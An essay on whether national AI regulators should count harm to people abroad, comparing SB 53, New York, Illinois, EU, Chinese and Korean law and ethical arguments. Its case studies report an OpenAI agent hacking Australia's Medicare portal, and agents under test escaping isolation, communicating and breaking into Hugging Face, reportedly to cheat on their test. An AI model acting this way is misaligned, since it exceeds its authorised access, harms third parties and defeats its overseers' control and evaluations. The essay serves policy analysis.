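# Whether national AI regulators should weigh risks borne by foreigners

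## What a regulator's mandate is and how AI harm crosses borders

An AI regulator is a public body with legal power to set or enforce rules for companies that build and sell artificial intelligence. Nearly every such body belongs to a single country and answers to that country's legislature and courts. But a company can train a model in one country and sell access to it in a hundred others the same day, and people who have never used the model can be harmed by what others do with it. How much weight, if any, a national regulator should give to harm to people abroad is a question of both ethics and law. Regulators of carbon emissions, nuclear reactors and rocket launches faced the same question before AI regulators did.

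### Mandates

A regulator has only the powers that a legislature has given it, usually in a statute, whereas the legislature may act on any subject its constitution allows. The purposes and powers in that statute make up the regulator's mandate. The mandate also determines whose welfare the regulator is to protect, though often only by implication. A phrase such as "public safety", for example, does not specify which public. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, lists "role clarity" first in its *Best Practice Principles* for the governance of regulators. A regulator lacks that clarity if it cannot tell whether its job includes protecting people abroad.

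In the United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, Congress hands rulemaking to agencies largely because they have the technical expertise to fill in the details of a programme, according to the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026). A valid rule binds everyone as a statute would. To make one, an agency must normally publish a proposal, take public comments and answer them. A court may strike the rule down if the agency acted arbitrarily, skipped a required procedure, violated a constitutional right or exceeded its statutory authority.

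That last ground matters most here because officials who care about people abroad can act on that concern only if their statute allows it. The Communications Act of 1934, for example, gave the Federal Communications Commission authority over "interstate and foreign commerce in wire and radio communication" but withheld authority over service within a single state. When the commission later tried to override state rules on how telephone companies wrote off the cost of their equipment, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against it in *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. Federal Communications Commission* (1986). Even if the policy was sensible, Congress had denied the commission authority over the subject.

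### Counting costs and benefits

Many regulators must also show that a rule is worth having, usually through cost-benefit analysis, in which an analyst adds up the rule's gains and losses in money and compares the totals. In the United States, the general requirement comes from a 1993 presidential order, which is still in force as amended. The Congressional Research Service explains that agencies must carry out this analysis for any economically significant rule, and a White House office reviews the result. Presidents have changed the process repeatedly, so what a regulator counts depends partly on who is president.

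To include deaths in a cost-benefit analysis, governments use the value of a statistical life, the amount at which they value preventing one expected death. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $100 to lower their own risk of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. The value of a statistical life is then $10 million, somewhat below the figures that US agencies have used in recent years. Economists usually infer it from the extra pay that workers demand for dangerous jobs, or from surveys. It applies to small reductions in risk across many people, and governments don't use it to decide what to spend on rescuing a named person.

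This arithmetic doesn't settle whose gains and losses to count. That question is called standing, and it is separate from standing to sue in court. A hypothetical rule might require a developer to spend $500 million on safeguards that would prevent 20 deaths in the developer's own country and 180 elsewhere, with each prevented death valued at $10 million. If only residents have standing, the benefits come to $200 million and the rule fails. If everyone has standing, the benefits come to $2 billion and the rule passes easily.

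A cost-benefit analysis can include people abroad and still give them less weight. People with lower incomes can pay less to reduce a risk, so an analyst who estimates a separate figure for each country will put a lower value on deaths in poor ones. If each death abroad is valued at $1 million, the benefits of the hypothetical rule drop to $380 million, and it fails the cost-benefit test again. In many decisions about AI, officials judge whether a danger is acceptable without doing such a calculation, but they still have in mind the danger to particular people.

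### Externalities that cross a border

In economics, an externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone outside the transaction that produced it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research synthesis that grew out of the 2023 summit of governments on AI safety, lists externalities among the reasons AI companies may do too little to reduce harm. Its example is a system that lets users create sexual images of people without their consent. The victims suffer the psychological and social harm, which the developer's costs of making the product don't include.

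The textbook remedy is a regulator, who stands outside the company and can count the victim's loss. This works less well when the victim lives in another country, because neither the company nor a regulator with a purely domestic mandate counts the loss. Bengio and colleagues point out that harm may occur outside the country where a company built or trained the system. They write that without strong international coordination, countries find it harder to deal with "cross-border externalities" and with firms that move to escape strict rules. Competition makes this worse because a government that sees AI as a strategic industry may hesitate to impose safety measures that it thinks its rivals will skip.

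The same paper notes that coordination also has drawbacks. It limits national sovereignty, leaves less room for countries to try different rules, and can require long negotiations between governments that want different things. The paper makes no policy recommendations. It discusses what countries might do together, and largely leaves open the narrower question of what a single regulator should do about foreign harm while no agreement exists.

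### Three ways a domestic decision reaches foreigners

A model can leave its home country by several routes. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), an early proposal for a global oversight body, mentions online access to a model on the company's own servers, public release of a downloadable version, and theft. People abroad can then be affected in three ways, which give a regulator quite different reasons to care.

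A **shared catastrophe** harms the regulator's own country along with others. For example, an amateur might use a model to make a contagious pathogen, causing an outbreak that spreads to every continent, including the developer's own. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released new models in 2025 with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), names four dangers that recur in the policies of rival powers: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and systems that escape their operators' control. It says these would be catastrophic for all the powers at once, but that is not true in every case. A pandemic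 would probably spare nobody, but a cyberattack can black out one country without affecting its neighbours, so the same kind of misuse may or may not produce a shared catastrophe.

**Exported harm** arises from activity in one country and falls mainly or wholly on people in others. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) notes that models produce unsafe outputs more readily in languages with little machine-readable text than in English, and that an AI-powered scam in East Africa might run through mobile money services in local languages. A developer that tested its safeguards mostly in English could miss this weakness, and its home regulator, hearing only from people at home, might never receive a complaint. Exported harm can also occur without a criminal, as it did when an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare portal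 in June 2026.

When a regulator delays or restricts a model, people abroad lose whatever good it would have done them. Under an American executive order of June 2026, which the GCSP piece describes, federal agencies are to design a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. If a developer holds back its worldwide launch for the full 30 days, a hospital in Chennai waits as long as one in Chicago. The benefits can be large. AI has helped to screen more than 600,000 people in India for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness, and the United Nations panel credits the programme with saving thousands of patients from preventable loss of sight. The panel does not mention any delay caused by a foreign regulator, and it stresses that the screening succeeded because a network of clinics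 already existed to treat the patients it found. A month's delay therefore does less harm in places without such a network.

Unlike the other two patterns, lost benefits give a regulator reason to be more lenient. A regulator that considers foreigners may therefore find reasons for both strictness and leniency, sometimes in the same case. The clearest example is the release of an open-weight model, whose numerical parameters the developer publishes for anyone to download. The developer cannot monitor how people use the model or stop them from removing its safeguards. Yet the United Nations panel also counts it as an advantage of such models that a country can keep sensitive data at home and that no foreign supplier can cut off access.

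### Where the developers are

The mismatch between who decides and who is exposed would matter less if every country had its own frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, but very few do. *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, gives an October 2026 estimate, based on customs records, that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Models are similarly concentrated. Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* counts 50 notable models in 2025 from the United States, 30 from China, 5 from South Korea, and one each from Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom. The list is hand-picked, so the proportions are more informative than the totals. Competition between companies has done little to spread the industry geographically. The OECD finds that the number of developers at the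 frontier of quality and price rose from two to eight in three years, but the overwhelming majority of leading models still come from the United States or China.

The users are far more scattered. OpenAI alone serves around one billion people, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Even if every US resident were among them, about two thirds would live elsewhere. People who don't use AI can also lose money to a phishing message or catch an engineered disease, so roughly everyone is exposed. The United States has about 4% of the world's people and China about 17%, so nearly four in five people live in neither country and have no vote over the officials there whose decisions affect them. Residents of China do not choose their national leaders in competitive elections either. Trager and colleagues complained in 2023 that everyone has a stake in how governments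 control AI but not everyone has meaningful representation, and later figures support them. The United Nations panel repeats an estimate that 118 countries, most of them in the global South, take no part in the major international discussions of AI governance.

Countries exposed to harm from a foreign model can protect their own people to some extent. A government may ban a service, prosecute local fraudsters or set conditions on what its hospitals buy. But it cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded, and a ban cannot stop an attack launched from abroad. The United Nations panel finds that most countries, including many advanced economies, also lack the technical expertise to assess the most capable models. The regulator in the developer's home country is often the only one that can act before release.

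### Weighing foreign risk and governing conduct abroad

Weighing foreign risk is easily confused with claiming extraterritorial jurisdiction. A regulator weighs foreign risk when it takes account of effects abroad in regulating conduct at home. For example, an American agency deciding whether a California company may release a model might consider deaths that its staff expect the release to cause in Brazil. The company is in the United States, any appeal goes to an American court, and nobody in Brazil has received an order. A regulator claims extraterritorial jurisdiction when it asserts legal power over conduct outside its own country. The same agency would be doing this if it fined a company in Shenzhen for the way it trained a model there, and China would have an obvious grievance.

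The objection that no country should police the world is a fair one against the fine in Shenzhen, but it doesn't apply to the decision in California, where the only legal issue is which reasons the agency's statute allows it to consider. The power to regulate a company is separate from the power to consider foreign harm. An agency may have full authority over a company and still break the law by relying on a reason outside its mandate. A legislature could also let an agency pursue companies overseas while telling it to consider only residents at home. Some laws are harder to classify. A rule for every company that sells into a country, wherever it trains its models, governs a domestic sale but also changes behaviour abroad. Weighing foreign risk can still affect other countries. If the agency blocks the California release to protect Brazilians, they lose the model too, perhaps without having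 been consulted.

### Four views

There are four main positions on what a regulator owes to people abroad. On the domestic-welfare view, a regulator should count only gains and losses to the people of its own country. The self-interest view has the same aim, but counts foreign harm when it would rebound on the regulator's own country or when counting it would lead other countries to do the same in return. A third position starts from the no-harm rule of international law, under which a state must take due care that activities under its control do not cause significant harm to other states. This standard, which lawyers call due diligence, requires proper effort but does not require that the effort succeed. Cosmopolitanism holds that every person's interests matter equally, whatever their nationality, so a regulator should give a death abroad the same weight as a death at home.

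## What current AI laws say about people abroad

No major AI law openly adopts one of these four views. Legislators have written about "people", "the public" or "the market", usually without saying whether a victim in another country counts. The answer depends on how a law defines serious harm, which models and services it covers, and whom a company must warn when something goes wrong. Provisions of the same law can differ on this. For example, California's definition of a catastrophe is not limited by geography, but its list of officials who may see accident reports includes no foreign officials.

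### California

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. All frontier developers must report certain accidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Most of these duties depend on the law's definition of catastrophic risk. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the statute in a database of AI laws, defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of "more than 50 people", or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful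 human supervision, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

The definition does not require the 50 people to be in California or even in the United States, so 51 deaths in Lagos would meet the test. Because the test counts people rather than assigning a monetary value to their lives, it also avoids the discount that a cost-benefit analysis may apply to deaths in poorer countries. The property test is harder to meet in poorer places. Homes and power stations are generally worth less in Lagos than in Los Angeles, so a cyberattack could wreck much more of the city before the damage reached $1 billion.

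California's legislators may not have thought about where the 50 people would be. Their findings mention benefits for "Californians and the California economy" and risks to "public safety", so the Act is weak evidence that they decided to protect people abroad. The Act also excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government" from its definition of catastrophic risk, an exclusion that probably matters more abroad than at home. If the US military used a model in a lawful operation that killed 60 foreign civilians, those deaths would not count.

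SB 53 mostly leaves companies to weigh the risks. The Office of Emergency Services reviews accident reports, but the Act gives it no power to block a release. Each large developer sets its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities and chooses its own safeguards. A developer would struggle to reconcile a plan that ignored deaths abroad with the Act's definition of catastrophic risk. The state's Attorney General could seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but no one else can sue for it, whether they live in California or abroad.

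People abroad do benefit from the published documents, which anyone can read online. The report that accompanies each new model must list the languages the model supports. But the Act doesn't require developers to test their safeguards in those languages, so a reader in Nairobi could learn that a model supports Swahili but not whether its safeguards work in Swahili.

Accident reports are confidential and shared less widely. A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", which includes harm from a catastrophic risk, death or injury that results from a model being stolen, tampered with or out of control, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. The Attorney General and the Office of Emergency Services may pass a report to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. Foreign governments aren't on the list. The Act doesn't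 expressly forbid officials to send them a report, but courts often take a list of permitted recipients to exclude everyone else. A foreign ministry could not obtain a report through a records request either, because the reports are exempt from California's public records law. Foreign officials can still report incidents to California, because the Act allows any "member of the public" to do so and sets no residence condition.

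A shorter deadline of 24 hours applies when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The developer must then tell an appropriate authority, which may be a law enforcement or public safety agency "with jurisdiction". The wording does not limit the duty to American agencies, and the Brazilian police would have jurisdiction if the people in danger were in Brazil. But the developer has to tell only one authority, so it could probably comply by calling the FBI. The rule also contains the phrase "as required by law", which might mean that another law has to require the disclosure first.

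The whistleblower provisions are more clearly domestic. They protect an employee who takes a warning to the state Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues, but not one who takes it to a foreign government.

### New York and Illinois

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* both copy California's definition almost word for word, including the exclusion for lawful federal activity. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the American Enterprise Institute's comparison of the three state laws, finds that they share a basic design of transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The think tank considers mandatory transparency the right way to start regulating a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

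Neither of the newer laws is yet in effect. New York's starts on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives the same date for Illinois and notes that the state is the first to require independent safety audits. Both laws set a normal reporting period of 72 hours, compared with California's 15 days.

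The state laws differ over who may see a report. Illinois repeats California's list of state and federal recipients. New York creates an office within its Department of Financial Services and lets it send reports to "other governmental entities" at its discretion. The office must take into account the severity of the incident and the need to coordinate with other agencies. The phrase does not restrict the office to American governments. As written, the law would let New York warn Australia about an incident there, but would not require it to.

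Proposals for using this power have been more modest. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that states could share confidential reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. Sharing them with another country would be harder, if only because the New York office may consider American national security before it sends anything.

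New York's law applies only to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State", but it does not restrict where the victims must be. Any model on general sale in the United States is likely to qualify, and if it contributed to a catastrophe in Manila, the deaths there would still meet the definition.

### The federal government

There is no comparable federal statute. In June 2026, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy 2026) reported that Congress had stalled on federal AI rules while the states pressed ahead. In November, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, still treated federal policy on frontier models as unsettled. The executive order of June 2026 sets up a voluntary scheme, so it creates no duty to people at home or abroad.

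An earlier order, from December 2025, sets up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court but does not itself invalidate any of them, according to Loyola University Chicago's *Trump's Executive Order Signals Federal Disruption for New State AI Laws*. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the government's stated goal is a federal framework that overrides the patchwork of state rules. All three state laws refer to "50 people" without limiting where those people are. If Congress passes a federal framework, it could replace that wording with a narrower definition, perhaps without anyone debating the effect on foreigners.

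### The European Union

The EU's AI Act is much more explicit about place. Article 1, which Hannes Snellman's *AI Act* reproduces with the official explanatory recitals, aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights against "the harmful effects of AI systems in the Union". Article 2 applies the Act to "affected persons that are located in the Union", among others. This category depends on location rather than nationality, so a Kenyan student in Lyon is an affected person under this article but a French engineer in Nairobi is not. One recital repeats an earlier ethical guideline that AI should "benefit all human beings", but it also describes the guidelines as non-binding.

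Under the EU AI Act, developers of general-purpose models that carry "systemic risk" have extra duties to assess dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents. Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk must have "a significant impact on the Union market". Article 55 requires developers to assess and mitigate such risks "at Union level".

A catastrophe that also hit Europe, such as a pandemic, would easily pass this test because it would close European businesses. Harm that falls mostly abroad might not pass, since if a model helped criminals empty mobile money accounts across East Africa, its developer could argue that the thefts had barely affected the Union market.

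Hacker, Kasirzadeh and Edwards (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, criticise the market test for a different reason. They object that it excludes harms that matter to society but are hard to see in market data, such as large-scale discrimination, misinformation and environmental damage. They suspect that the limit comes from the Act's legal basis, Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows the Union to harmonise rules for its internal market. But they also point out that the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, rests on the same article and defines systemic risk without a market test. The treaty therefore doesn't seem to have required the wording. They do not challenge the definition's limit to the Union, which would still exclude harm in Kenya if the word "market" were removed.

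The laws' omission of people abroad may do less harm in practice than one would expect from their text, because developers usually sell much the same model everywhere. A safeguard that prevents a novice in Warsaw from making a pathogen will normally work in Nairobi too. The protection is weaker where the danger varies by region, as with scams in local languages.

The Act also allows European companies to export systems they may not sell at home. Article 5 bans practices such as certain kinds of social scoring, in which an organisation rates people on their behaviour and then treats them badly in unrelated situations. The ban on selling applies only to the Union market, so a company in Milan may build such a system for a government outside the Union. In 2023 the European Parliament proposed extending the Act to EU-based providers that sell prohibited systems abroad, but the final Article 2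 contains no such provision. Amnesty International called the outcome a double standard, since companies could profit abroad from technology the Union considers too harmful for its own residents.

The position is less clear if the European company runs the banned system itself. Article 2 covers organisations established in the Union that use AI systems, without specifying where the use must take place. A company in Milan that scored its own customers in Nairobi might therefore be breaking the law. But Article 1 describes the Act's rules as governing the use of AI systems "in the Union".

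### China and South Korea

China's 2023 *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* apply to services offered to the public in mainland China (Article 2). Organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to that public are exempt. A company in Hangzhou that ran a chatbot only for users in Indonesia would fall outside the measures, although other Chinese laws might still apply to it.

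South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Its stated purpose is to protect the rights and dignity of the Korean people, improve their quality of life and make the country more competitive. Article 4 extends the law to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users in Korea. The law has no matching provision for conduct in Korea that affects people elsewhere. But its definition of "high-impact" AI refers to risks to human life, physical safety and basic rights without mentioning nationality.

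| Law | Status in December 2026 | Whose harm or use counts | Who may receive incident or safety reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force | More than 50 people, no place named | State bodies and the federal government; in imminent danger, an authority "with jurisdiction" |
| New York, RAISE Act | Starts January 2027 | Same as California | A state office, which may inform "other governmental entities" |
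| Illinois, AI Safety Measures Act | Starts January 2027 | Same as California | State bodies and the federal government; same rule for imminent danger as California |
| EU, AI Act | In force in stages | Effects and people in the Union; impact on the Union market | The EU's AI Office and national authorities in the Union |
| China, 2023 Interim Measures | In force | Services to the public in mainland China | Chinese authorities |
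| South Korea, AI Basic Act | In force | The Korean people, market and users | South Korea's science ministry |

### The American and British institutes

The United States and Britain also have government institutes that test frontier models. They are not regulators and cannot give companies orders, but their missions show whom the two governments meant them to protect. Britain's, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, had the broadest stated purpose of any body discussed here: to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. In February 2025 it became the AI Security Institute, and the minister responsible, Peter Kyle, spoke more narrowly of protecting British citizens and those of allied countries.

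The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. The Commerce Department told it to focus on national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and to assess the AI systems of foreign adversaries. It also told the centre to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. Other countries appear in these instructions mainly as competitors or as sources of unwelcome rules.

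### The Medicare breach

The June 2026 breach at Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, is a good test of these laws because the developer was American, the victim was a foreign government and nobody was hurt. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) takes most of its detail from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament on 23 November. The dates below are Australian.

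- 19 June: An internal OpenAI agent, working without the usual safeguards of a public model, is researching medical spending. It fails to get non-public data from one government health agency and turns to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, which belongs to another agency, Services Australia. Between about 4 and 5 a.m. it hacks into the portal.
- 12 August: By this date OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach, after a retrospective review of billions of agent runs.
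- 10 September: At 2.42 a.m. OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia keeps for cybersecurity tip-offs from the public. Nobody notices the message that day.
- 11 September: Staff find the email in a daily sweep of the inbox, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- 15 September: Services Australia confirms that the vulnerability is real.
- About 19 September: The Prime Minister's office, the national cybersecurity officials and Australia's own AI Safety Institute learn of the breach, nine days after the email.
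- 24 September: Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes it public.

The agent had found a way to run commands on the server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, created a small test file, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records, other personal information or login details, deleted anything, or kept its access.

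The Australian government agrees that the agent accessed no personal information. In the Associated Press story *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (ABC News, 2026), Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles calls the data "not particularly sensitive" and says it has since been made public. Albanese dates the breach to 18 July in the same story, but the tabled documents are more likely to be right because they give hours as well as dates.

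### Who had to tell Australia

OpenAI told Australia about the breach 83 days after it happened, and at least 29 days after its security team had recorded it. None of the AI laws above seems to have required OpenAI to disclose the breach.

SB 53 was in force and covered OpenAI, but the breach doesn't appear to meet its definition of a critical safety incident. The agent injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion of damage. Deceiving its developer could have made the breach reportable only if that substantially increased the risk of a catastrophe, and the published accounts describe no such deception. The 24-hour rule applies only to critical safety incidents that put people in imminent physical danger. The New York and Illinois laws had not taken effect, and their definitions would have led to the same result.

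The EU's law was no more useful. It excludes most research and testing before a model goes on the market. The exclusion does not cover tests in real-world conditions, which might include an agent working on the live internet, but an American company's breach of an Australian server has no obvious connection to the EU. Even a reportable incident would be reported to the AI Office in Brussels and to authorities in EU countries.

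Australian law also had a reporting gap. *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, says that recent Australian laws require firms to disclose an intrusion within 72 hours. Services Australia could not report the breach because it hadn't noticed it. Policy experts told Reuters that the government may now make AI companies report breaches for which they are responsible. Since that would be a new obligation, it suggests that the current one applies only to the organisation that suffers the intrusion, not to the one whose agent commits it.

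The main reason SB 53 did not require a report was that the harm was too small. It would not have required one if the portal had belonged to Nevada either. Nationality would matter in a worse case. Suppose an agent had disabled hospital equipment and seriously injured 60 Australians. SB 53 would count those injuries in full, and OpenAI would have to report them to California within 15 days. The Australian government could rely only on the uncertain wording of the 24-hour rule, or on OpenAI or the US government choosing to inform it. In a Carnegie report, Ziosi expects that many governments will want incident reports when models cause serious harm "within their borders". At present, a government gets such reports mainly when the developer is located in its country.

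### Hugging Face and OpenAI's request

A second hack shows that the threshold also excludes American victims. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of a group of agents and had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking. The agents were meant to stay isolated from one another, but Narayan recounts that they found a way to communicate, worked together to reach the internet and broke into Hugging Face, an American company whose platform developers use to share AI models. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, writes that the agents were reportedly looking for information to help them cheat on the test.

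*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California decided the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, told Pho that Newsom should have signed an earlier, broader bill that he vetoed.

OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 but asked California on 21 August to strengthen it. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the company wanted the law to require developers to monitor new models during training and testing and catch serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems or reading confidential information. It also wanted stricter cybersecurity rules throughout development. One expert suggested that such requirements might protect OpenAI's lead, because smaller competitors would find them harder to afford.

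Continuous monitoring might have caught the Medicare agent in June instead of August, but it would not have determined whom OpenAI had to tell. When the company published its request, its security team had known about the breach for at least nine days, and Australia did not learn of it for another 20 days.

### Australia's response

Albanese told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company had taken "way too long" and that its way of notifying the government was unacceptable. Services Australia closed the portal and moved the data to more secure systems. The government set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and an inquiry will examine whether prosecutors could charge OpenAI with a crime and why Australia's own security agencies missed the breach. Reuters counted at least four Australian government websites that the agents had accessed, and the premier of New South Wales said one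 agent had entered a state database of crime research.

Australia was already preparing AI laws for 2027, and the breach has strengthened the case for them. The laws will probably now include a duty on AI companies to report intrusions by their own agents, although it is unclear whether Canberra could enforce it against a company in San Francisco. The laws could also strain relations with the United States, where the Trump administration is already angry about Australia's ban on social media for under-16s and its levies on platforms that carry news. Henry Fraser, who researches technology law at Queensland University of Technology, told Reuters that the government either doesn't expect a backlash from Washington or has decided that voters' worries about AI matter more.

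## The case for counting only domestic welfare

For decades American agencies left people abroad out of their calculations without having to explain why. From 2010, agencies writing climate rules began to value each ton of carbon dioxide by the damage it would do to the whole world, a figure known as the social cost of carbon. The economists Ted Gayer and W. Kip Viscusi responded with the fullest defence of the earlier practice, *Determining the Proper Scope of Climate Change Policy Benefits in U.S. Regulatory Analyses* (2016), in which they argued that an American rule should be justified by what it does for Americans.

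Counting only domestic benefits can change whether a rule's climate benefits exceed its cost. The Environmental Protection Agency estimated that its 2014 proposal to limit carbon dioxide from power plants would bring climate benefits of $30 billion in 2030. Gayer and Viscusi calculate that only $2.1 billion to $6.9 billion of this would have gone to Americans, less than the $7.3 billion cost of complying. For the low figure, they took the American share of climate damage from an economic model. For the high one, they assumed that it matched the American share of world output. The proposal could still pass a cost-benefit test with either figure, because the agency also expected large health gains from cleaner air.

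Most economists seem to favour counting the global effects of carbon emissions, according to Resources for the Future's *Global Benefit–Cost Analysis in US Climate Policy*, which treats Gayer and Viscusi as strong dissenters. But economics cannot settle the matter, because the principles of cost-benefit analysis do not determine whose costs and benefits count, as Gayer and Viscusi accept. Legal Planet's *Whose Benefits Count?* (2014), a blog post that defends the EPA against them, also treats the choice as a policy question. The dispute is about what officials owe to whom, and most of the arguments apply to AI as well as to carbon.

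### The regulator as its citizens' agent

On the domestic-welfare view, a regulator should serve its own citizens, much as an adviser who manages a client's savings does not share the returns with strangers, however poor they are. Citizens elect the legislature that writes the regulator's mandate, and they pay for its work through taxes and higher prices. Gayer and Viscusi describe the usual practice as adding up benefits across the political jurisdiction whose citizens bear the cost. A US state that cleans a river counts the gain to its own residents and ignores people downstream in the next state. The federal government can correct this with a matching grant, which lowers the state's cost of clean water enough that it chooses the amount that is best for the whole country. No foreign government pays the United States such a grant for cutting emissions, or pays California to make AI developers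 more careful.

Thomas Nagel's *The Problem of Global Justice* (2005) offers a philosophical basis for treating citizens and foreigners differently. Citizens must obey their country's laws, and the state also makes those laws in their name. Nagel thinks these two facts together entitle citizens to ask why the laws leave some of them worse off than others. Foreigners have no such entitlement, because even when an immigration rule ruins the prospects of a person it keeps out, the state does not ask that person to accept the rule as their own. Nagel concludes that the state owes foreigners respect for their basic human rights, but not equal consideration.

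The British political theorist David Miller puts more weight on nationality. In *Justice for Earthlings*, he argues that principles of justice are rooted in particular social contexts, and that national boundaries make global justice different from justice within a society. His earlier book *On Nationality* (1995) holds that members of a nation owe each other more than they owe people in general, because a shared national identity itself creates obligations.

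Nagel's argument offers less support for counting only domestic welfare than it may seem to, because it is about inequality of wealth and opportunity, not deaths from, say, an engineered virus. He includes respecting rights against violence and rescuing people in immediate danger among the duties that everyone owes to everyone. He would probably let an American regulator ignore that a new model will make Ohio richer and leave Malawi unchanged, but it is much less clear that he would let it ignore a model that helps someone kill Malawians.

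The argument also raises an awkward question about what China's government owes its people. Pomona College's *Nagel on Global Justice* (2018), a set of class notes, records a worry that people under an authoritarian government would have weaker claims on it because they are less responsible for its laws. Nagel answers that even a colonial government owes its subjects justice, because it claims authority over them and expects more than submission to force. By that reasoning, a Chinese regulator owes full consideration to people in China because of what the state demands of them, whether or not they chose their government.

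Acting as someone's agent does not normally permit harming third parties. An adviser may use all of a client's money for the client's benefit, but may not poison a neighbour's well to raise the value of the client's land, even if the client consents. In *Ruthlessness in Public Life*, Nagel says that public office can change what morality requires of an official, but the official's acts are still their own.

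Defenders can reply that a regulator who fails to stop a company has not itself harmed anyone, and has only declined to protect people it does not serve. This reply is more convincing for California, where SB 53 gives officials no power to block a release, than it would be for an agency that licensed models, because a licence is a decision to allow a particular release. The no-harm rule is also difficult to apply, mainly because it is unclear how far a state must restrain private companies.

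The premise that citizens bear the cost is weaker for AI than for power plants. Most users of American models live abroad, and they would pay part of the cost of making those models safer. Gayer and Viscusi argue that an analyst who counts global benefits must also count global costs. By the same logic, a purely domestic analysis should leave out costs that fall on foreigners. The hypothetical rule described earlier costs $500 million and prevents 20 deaths at home and 180 abroad. If the developer recovers the whole cost from its customers, two thirds of it from customers abroad, the domestic cost is about $167 million. The domestic benefits are $200 million, so the rule passes a domestic cost-benefit test that gives no weight to the 180 deaths abroad.

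In 1989, the EPA left losses to Canada out of its analysis of an asbestos ban, which made the ban look less costly. A Canadian mining company objected. In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), a federal appeals court ruled that the agency did not have to consider effects on people outside the United States, though it threw out much of the ban for other reasons.

### Each state looks after its own people

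Someone can believe that everyone matters equally and still want each regulator to concentrate on its own country. Children generally do better when each family looks after its own than when every adult is vaguely responsible for all of them. The philosopher Robert Goodin has made a well-known argument of this kind about states. A large part of its appeal is that regulators know more about their own countries. Kenya's central bank, for example, can find out how people there use mobile money and whether an extra identity check would shut out customers without papers, while an official in Sacramento would mostly be guessing.

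This arrangement protects everyone only if each state can do its part, and most lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. If its purpose is to protect everyone, a person whose government cannot protect her has a claim on some other government that can. Nagel also allows for such a claim. He considers people's claims to justice on other societies secondary to their claims on fellow citizens, and he accepts a duty to rescue people in desperate circumstances anywhere.

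Competence also depends on the task. Kenyan officials are better placed to warn customers about a scam and prosecute the people running it. But a developer is best placed to test, before release, whether its safeguards work in Swahili, and its home regulator can most easily require it to do so. Kenya could make such tests a condition of sale, but a company might prefer to leave a small market. It would therefore be sensible to leave policing to Kenyan officials and oversight of testing before release to the developer's home regulator. But that regulator would need a reason to care about losses in Kenya, which it does not have under the domestic-welfare view.

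### Leaving trade-offs to elected governments

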